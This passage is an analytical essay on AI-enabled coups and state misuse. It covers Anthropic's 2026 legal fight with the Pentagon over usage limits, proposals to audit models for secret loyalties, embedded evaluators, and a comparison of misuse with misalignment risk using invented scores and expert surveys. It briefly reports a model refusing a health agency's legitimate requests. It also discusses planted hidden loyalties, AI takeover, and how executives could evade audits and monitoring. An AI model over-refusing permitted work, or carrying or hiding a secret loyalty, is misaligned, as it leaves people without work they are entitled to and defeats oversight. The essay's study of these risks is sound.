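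This gave defenders a head start, and several organisations besides Anthropic had the model. But an organisation that Anthropic left out had no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic later began selling Fable to everyone and reserving Mythos for approved users, which reduces the problem because the public gets most of the same model's abilities. The company's November pause on releasing more advanced models could widen the gap in access again if its staff keep using them.

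A single national AI project would concentrate power much more than several competing companies would. Supporters argue that it would end the race between American companies, put more money into safety and make models harder to steal. These advantages would help against terrorists and foreign spies. But Forethought warns that nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. The army and the civil service would also depend on one supplier for all their AI.

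Forethought would therefore avoid a single project unless it were needed to reduce other risks. If a government built one anyway, Forethought would want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models. A government would be most likely to create such a project in an emergency, so these conditions would help only if the president couldn't suspend them during one.

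### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company can limit how a government uses its AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

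On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and some other agencies six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

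The government argued partly on democratic grounds that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, or AFPI, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

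Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote that he feared the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic had wanted the military to phone for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law gave Americans too little protection. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

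The democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to direct military operations, but weaker against one that refuses to sell a product for two specific purposes when the military can buy from someone else. The evidence did little to support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model the military has installed, and the government didn't rebut this.

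For the same reason, Anthropic couldn't have enforced its limits. They were promises in a contract, and the company couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. If the Pentagon had accepted the limits and then broken them, Anthropic might never have found out.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company went to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin struck down that designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The same court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* had already suspended the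 ban in March.

The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough for the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

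On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

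Unless that happens, the military can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling protects the company's business with other agencies and its unrelated work for military contractors. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits, and even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI companies.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to stop by the end of August, but took longer because so many systems contained the model. The Pentagon had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Officials were also introducing frontier models adapted for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,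 2026).

### What a developer can refuse

Anthropic refused new terms for its own model, but it couldn't stop the government from buying another company's. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reported to be in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor.

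Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several companies, so that no single company can plant a secret loyalty in every weapon. But this weakens another protection, because a government with several suppliers can replace any company that objects to an illegal or dangerous use. Limits on such uses would have held only if every capable supplier had insisted on them, or if the law had imposed them on all suppliers.

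The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic little power either. When the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order, the military's Maven system reportedly still used Claude. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover.

Trained refusals are the only technical safeguard that stays with a model when it runs on a customer's computers. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from America's disease-control agency, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup could likewise refuse a president's requests. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it and could reject one that refuses too much. The appeals court's decision also gives other companies more reason to avoid selling such a model.

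Employees may be a stronger check. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Former military leaders filed another. Employees' threats to resign will matter as long as the companies need people to do the research.

### Measures against coups

Forethought's proposals address the three risk factors for coups, which are singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes legal limits on what the state may do with AI. The table shows the main measures from both and who could undo each one.

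| Measure | What it would make harder | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Using an obedient AI workforce to seize power | Company leaders, or a government that switches models |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Planting a hidden loyalty | Company leaders, unless a law or contract requires audits |
| Share strong models with several institutions | Keeping the best AI for a few people | Whoever controls the models |
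| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Controlling a whole army through one company's AI | The government |
| Give courts authority over autonomous weapons | Using robots against the constitution | The legislature, or a commander who disables the mechanism |
| Ban autonomous weapons at home | Using them against protesters or a parliament | The legislature, or a president who ignores the ban |
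| Stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk | Watching a whole population without warrants | The legislature, or agencies that evade the rule |

Forethought proposes giving auditors access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced both, to help them find secret loyalties. To guard against later tampering, a company could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places and check it regularly, since any change to the parameters would change the fingerprint. This would not reveal a loyalty planted before the company took the fingerprint, so Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of training.

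A court's authority over autonomous weapons depends on how it is enforced. A president could ignore a court order, but would also have to defeat the hardware if judges had a physical off-switch that the army couldn't bypass. Amodei also suggests training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, which would be hardest when a court and a president disagreed.

Amodei's proposal on bulk data addresses part of the surveillance dispute. American agencies can now buy information that people have shared with private companies and use it for domestic surveillance. A contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would presumably let them analyse it with AI. Closing this gap in the law would restrict agencies whichever company supplied their AI, while Anthropic's contract could cover only its own. Amodei also wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action to have AI at least as good as the government's,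 which would help critics whom a president singled out for investigation.

He proposes compulsory tests of frontier models for four risks, including hacking and automated AI research, but not for the seizure of power. The government could block a model only over those four risks. The test for automated research would still help indirectly, since it could reveal that a company was about to pull far ahead of its rivals.

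Amodei wants to keep the list short to protect companies from officials who might block their models out of political favouritism, and his own company's experience shows that this danger is real. Also, if a government tested whether models would help with coups, a possible plotter would be in charge of the test. Independent evaluators could run it instead, for example by asking a model to plan the arrest of a legislature's members and checking whether it refused.

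Forethought admits that a leader seizing power could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that most such people are probably opportunists who would act only if an easy chance appeared. This is convincing for a company executive, who might never consider a coup unless he found that he alone controlled the best AI. It is less convincing for a president who is already filling the courts with supporters, because he would want to remove the safeguards too.

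### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw the models that companies chose to show them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

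Such evaluators could notice that a company's internal models were far better than the ones it sold. METR has already found something similar. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so the public couldn't check much of METR's reasoning.

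The evaluators would find a secret loyalty harder to detect, because a careful executive would try to plant it outside the agreed scope of their tests. They also can't see what an army does with a model on its own computers.

Nothing announced so far suggests that either company has a legal duty to keep its evaluators, so a chief executive planning a coup could probably remove them. Their removal would at least be a visible warning to employees and the public, which might be the main benefit of having evaluators there.

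Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

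### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that would bring auditors into more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

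Good auditors of internal controls could find out whether one executive can copy a model, turn off its monitoring or retrain it without a colleague's approval. Someone trying to plant a secret loyalty in a model would use those weaknesses. The auditors would be less likely to discover a plot by people who followed the procedures and had the authority to approve each step. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may want to be hired again the following year.

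The commitments cover the companies but not the agencies that buy their models. An auditor at OpenAI could confirm that the company had sold the Pentagon a model with certain safeguards, but not that the Pentagon had kept them or used the model lawfully. The companies could withdraw from a voluntary accord, and a president could stop asking them to honour it. Congress could require the audits and have the auditors report to members of both parties, so that neither a chief executive nor a president could cancel the audits alone.

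## What state and elite misuse does to the crossover claim

The crossover claim is that misalignment overtakes misuse as the larger risk as AI improves. It combines all misuse into one risk, but safeguards should reduce misuse by small groups much more than misuse by states and elites. Using a separate curve for each kind of misuse changes when, and whether, misalignment becomes the larger risk.

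### Two misuse curves instead of one

The table scores each risk by its expected harm per year at four levels of AI capability. Level 1 is AI that mostly answers questions, and level 4 is AI that could run an army or seize power for itself. The scores are invented to show the logic and are not estimates.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group misuse | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
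| State and elite misuse | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All misuse | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Misalignment | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Misuse by small groups rises while AI is supplying skills they lack, then falls as defences improve. Misuse by states and elites keeps rising because better AI replaces more of the people a ruler needs.

Misalignment overtakes small-group misuse between levels 2 and 3. Including state and elite misuse delays the crossover to between levels 3 and 4, and misalignment ends just one point ahead. If misalignment reached only 5 at level 4, it would never overtake total misuse.

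State and elite misuse also overtakes small-group misuse. If the scores change steadily between levels, it does so at about level 2.3, slightly before misalignment does at 2.5. The largest of the three risks is therefore small-group misuse at first, then state and elite misuse until level 3, and misalignment after that.

Whether misalignment is "the largest risk" depends partly on how people group the risks. Just above level 3, misalignment is larger than either kind of misuse but smaller than the two together. The combined misuse risk is the right comparison for someone asking whether people or AI systems are the greater danger. It is less useful for someone deciding what to work on, because a measure against one kind of misuse, such as DNA screening, does not prevent coups.

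### Three readings of the claim

The crossover claim is most convincing as a claim about small groups only. The argument about states doesn't undermine it, because nothing a president does with AI changes how many terrorists there are or how well hospitals defend their computers. The claim is weakest on biology, where small-group misuse might not level off. If the small-group score rose to 4 and then 5 instead of falling, misalignment would only match it at level 3 but would still score higher at level 4.

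If the crossover claim is applied to all misuse, the crossover comes later and the claim may be false. In the table, the crossover moves from about level 2.5 to about level 3.7, so people would remain the larger danger even after AI could do much of the work of soldiers and officials. A government that moved its attention from misuse to misalignment at level 2.5 would do so just as the danger from its own leaders was growing fastest.

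The crossover claim can also mean that misuse arrives before misalignment. This is probably right, since governments already use commercial models for surveillance and criminals use them for hacking, while no AI system has come close to taking over a country. But this order doesn't imply a crossover, because misuse arrives first in the table whether misalignment ends at 8 or at 5, and misalignment overtakes all misuse only if it ends at 8. The order may also not hold for coups that use almost no human helpers.

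### What could restore the crossover

The next table shows how different changes to the invented scores would move the point at which misalignment overtakes all misuse.

| Change | Level at which misalignment overtakes all misuse |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Misalignment reaches only 5 at level 4 | Never |
| State and elite misuse stops growing at 3 | 3.2 |
| Both of these changes | 3.5 |
| Misalignment is twice as high at levels 3 and 4 | 2.7 |
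| Small-group misuse rises to 4 and then 5 | Never |

If state and elite misuse stopped growing, the crossover would return even with the lower score for misalignment. Nuclear deterrence could stop the growth of misuse in wars between the largest powers, if it survives advances in AI. It would do much less to stop a government from using AI against its own people.

Suppose war and seizing or keeping power each account for half the score for state and elite misuse, and deterrence holds the war half at its level-2 value of 1. At level 4, the state and elite score is then 4 instead of 6, and the total misuse score is 5. This only ties with the lower misalignment score, which is also 5. Restoring the crossover would also require limits on coups and repression.

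Mutual checks, such as rival AI companies and courts that can shut AI systems down, might make state misuse level off in domestic politics. But these checks would have to get stronger as AI improved, to make up for the soldiers and officials who could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to obey. State misuse therefore seems more likely to level off in wars between nuclear powers than in politics at home.

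Misalignment might also rise faster than in the table. Redwood Research's guesses rise twentyfold as AI goes from making research three times faster to making it ten times faster, while the steepest rise between two levels in the table is tenfold. However, powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent misalignment, since an AI takeover would remove them too, but no such reason to limit their own ability to seize power.

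### What could remove it

Success in alignment would remove the crossover most directly because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, misuse would remain. It could also reverse a crossover that had already happened. If researchers learned how to check very capable AI, misalignment might fall from 8 to 4 at a fifth level while misuse stayed at 7, and the claim that misalignment stays ahead would then be false.

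The scores for misalignment and for state misuse also depend on each other, because a ruler needs AI that obeys. At level 4, the scores of 8 and 6 could be averages of two equally likely situations:

- **AI obeys.** State and elite misuse scores 11 and misalignment scores 1.
- **AI doesn't obey.** State and elite misuse scores 1 and misalignment scores 15.

Misalignment is the larger risk on average, but it is far smaller than misuse if alignment works and far larger if it doesn't. The crossover in the table would then come mainly from uncertainty about whether alignment will work. Good evidence on that question could settle the ranking at high capability more firmly than better estimates of how many leaders want to seize power.

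Better control of AI doesn't reduce both dangers equally. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and how well developers, governments and other institutions can monitor and stop them. They write it as

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

and add that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The idea is useful because it explains why more capable AI need not be more dangerous, if control improves at least as fast. But governments are on the controlling side of this formula, while in state misuse they are what someone has to control. A law that let a president inspect and shut down any AI system could reduce misalignment and make a coup easier.

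One catastrophe could also make another more or less likely. A dictator who seized the leading AI country might end the race between its companies, which would lower the risk of misalignment. But he might raise that risk by removing everyone who could check whether the AI was loyal. The scores don't include these effects, because each year's score is based on the assumption that no catastrophe has happened yet.

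### How severity changes the ranking

A score that multiplies probability by severity includes a moral judgement about how bad each outcome is. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often group together as existential:

- **Extinction.** Every human being is dead.
- **Irreversible collapse.** Some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the ability to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
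- **Permanent disempowerment.** People survive, perhaps in comfort, but humanity can never regain meaningful influence over its future.

A war that kills hundreds of millions is none of these if the survivors can rebuild. A permanent human dictatorship is harder to classify because one human would still have a great deal of influence, even though it resembles disempowerment for everyone else.

Suppose that, at high capability, there is a 1 per cent chance that misaligned AI causes extinction, a 2 per cent chance that a state sets up a lasting worldwide tyranny, and a 12 per cent chance that a state starts a recoverable war. Suppose also that the war would kill a tenth of humanity and the tyranny a fiftieth. These figures are invented too. The table gives extinction a weight of 100 and compares three ways of weighting the other two outcomes. Each cell shows the expected harm, with the weight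 in brackets.

| What matters most | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Recoverable war | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people alive now | 1.0 (100) | 0.04 (2) | 1.2 (10) | State misuse |
| Whether humanity has a free future | 1.0 (100) | 1.6 (80) | 0.12 (1) | State misuse |
| Whether humanity has a future at all | 1.0 (100) | 0.4 (20) | 0.12 (1) | Misalignment |

Each outcome ranks first in one row, although the probabilities are the same in all three. In the first row, the war matters most because it is much more likely than extinction. In the second, tyranny matters most because a future without freedom loses most of its value. In the third, most lives under tyranny are still worth living, so extinction is much worse. Someone who thought that endless tyranny would be worse than extinction might give tyranny a weight of 200, which would raise its expected harm to 4.

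The second row assumes that the tyranny lasts. If only one in ten such governments lasted, and the rest fell within decades and were counted as no worse than the war, the expected harm from tyranny would drop from 1.6 to about 0.18, and extinction would rank first. People who agree about the value of freedom could still rank the risks differently if they disagree about how long AI-backed rule would last.

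Another assumption behind the table is that AI takeover means extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs separate evidence, because people live all over the world in very different conditions and some can adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. If half of all AI takeovers left most people alive, misalignment would look less bad in the first and third rows. In the second row it might look almost as bad as before, because people ruled by AI wouldn't be free either.

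### What experts say about each danger

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the few surveys that ask separately about dangerous groups, authoritarian rulers and AI acting on its own. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

In the 2023 wave, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern various possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information worried the most researchers, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 73 per cent both for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. No scenario of AI pursuing its own aims was among the five that worried the most researchers.

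These answers mix how likely something is with how bad it would be, so they can't show which danger is larger. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the same wave, one group of researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because the second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause this outcome. If wording can double an estimate, small differences between estimates for misuse and misalignment mean little.

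More recent estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025, how likely 24 types of risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. After each round, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could change their own. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies add no new safeguards, and another in which they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

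| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Misalignment comes last of the three in both futures, as the crossover claim predicts for less capable AI, but the differences are well within the margins of error. The plausible range is 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and 12 to 25 per cent for power centralisation. The experts also answered before most of the advances of 2026, and about a fixed date instead of a level of capability, so their answers can't show which risk grows faster with capability.

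The categories don't match the three kinds of actor either. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone attackers with ordinary AI tools, a limitation that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "power centralization" to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and puts large-scale surveillance and propaganda in another category. State misuse is therefore split between at least three categories, each of which also includes other things. Adding up the categories wouldn't help, because a single event could fall into more than one.

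The study also set a low bar for catastrophe. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues accept that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the study understates the expected harm from power centralisation relative to risks that would only just reach the threshold.

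The choice of experts probably raised the figures. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though the higher threshold could explain most of the difference from the experts' figures. An older survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had a similar selection problem, because it asked people who had chosen careers in AI safety and governance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that these respondents were more concerned on average than those in earlier surveys.

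*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader sample of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risks. This is compatible with the higher estimates, because a researcher could believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about something that is already happening.

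Other surveys cover outcomes without specifying who causes them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The larger share doesn't imply a larger danger, because the first question is about whether something will happen and the second is only about whether a risk will grow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has separate questions on AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity and on democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. These separate mass death from loss of freedom, but they don't distinguish misuse by terrorists from misuse by a military.

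Researchers who study either misuse or misaligned AI in detail tend to leave out the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk deliberately ignored misaligned AI when it scored its misuse scenarios, and Redwood Research's guesses cover misaligned AI but not coups. Davidson covers both, and his rough guesses put AI-enabled coups and AI takeover about level. A real version of the first table would need separate scores for small groups, states and misaligned AI at several levels of capability, which none of these sources gives.

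### Rivals or partners in the argument

People often argue as if the danger must come either from humans or from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how common this is on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. They used three language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

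One group of 28 arguments about existential risk concerns whether the danger is human misuse or AI acting on its own. Eight speakers argue that AI is a tool without a will, so the danger is misuse rather than autonomous AI. Four other arguments in the group are that bias, fraud and unemployment are the real problems and AI catastrophe is speculative. Koçak and colleagues class all 12 as optimistic about existential risk. So people who bring up misuse in this debate are often giving a reason to worry less about AI takeover.

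The other 16 arguments are pessimistic. Seven are about the risk that a few organisations or states could use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently. Only three are about malevolent people who want to cause as much harm as possible, even though lone attackers dominate the usual examples of misuse. The numbers are small, and the podcast's guests aren't a random sample.

Elsewhere in the debate, misuse and loss of control appear as parts of the same danger. According to eleven arguments, technology is outpacing human wisdom, which makes accidents, recklessness and deliberate abuse all more likely. According to ten more, AI that improves itself could escape control or fall into the wrong hands before anyone has made it safe. The models merged similar arguments from different speakers, so some speakers may have mentioned only one of the dangers. Still, arguments that combine misuse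 and autonomous AI seem to be at least as common as arguments that present them as competing concerns.

Koçak and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists over existential risk concern causes or forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. Only 11 per cent concern values. Both sides can agree that extinction would be terrible without discussing how it compares with permanent dictatorship. Values may matter more when people compare misuse with misalignment, because someone who fears tyranny and someone who fears extinction could accept the same forecasts and still rank the two dangers differently.
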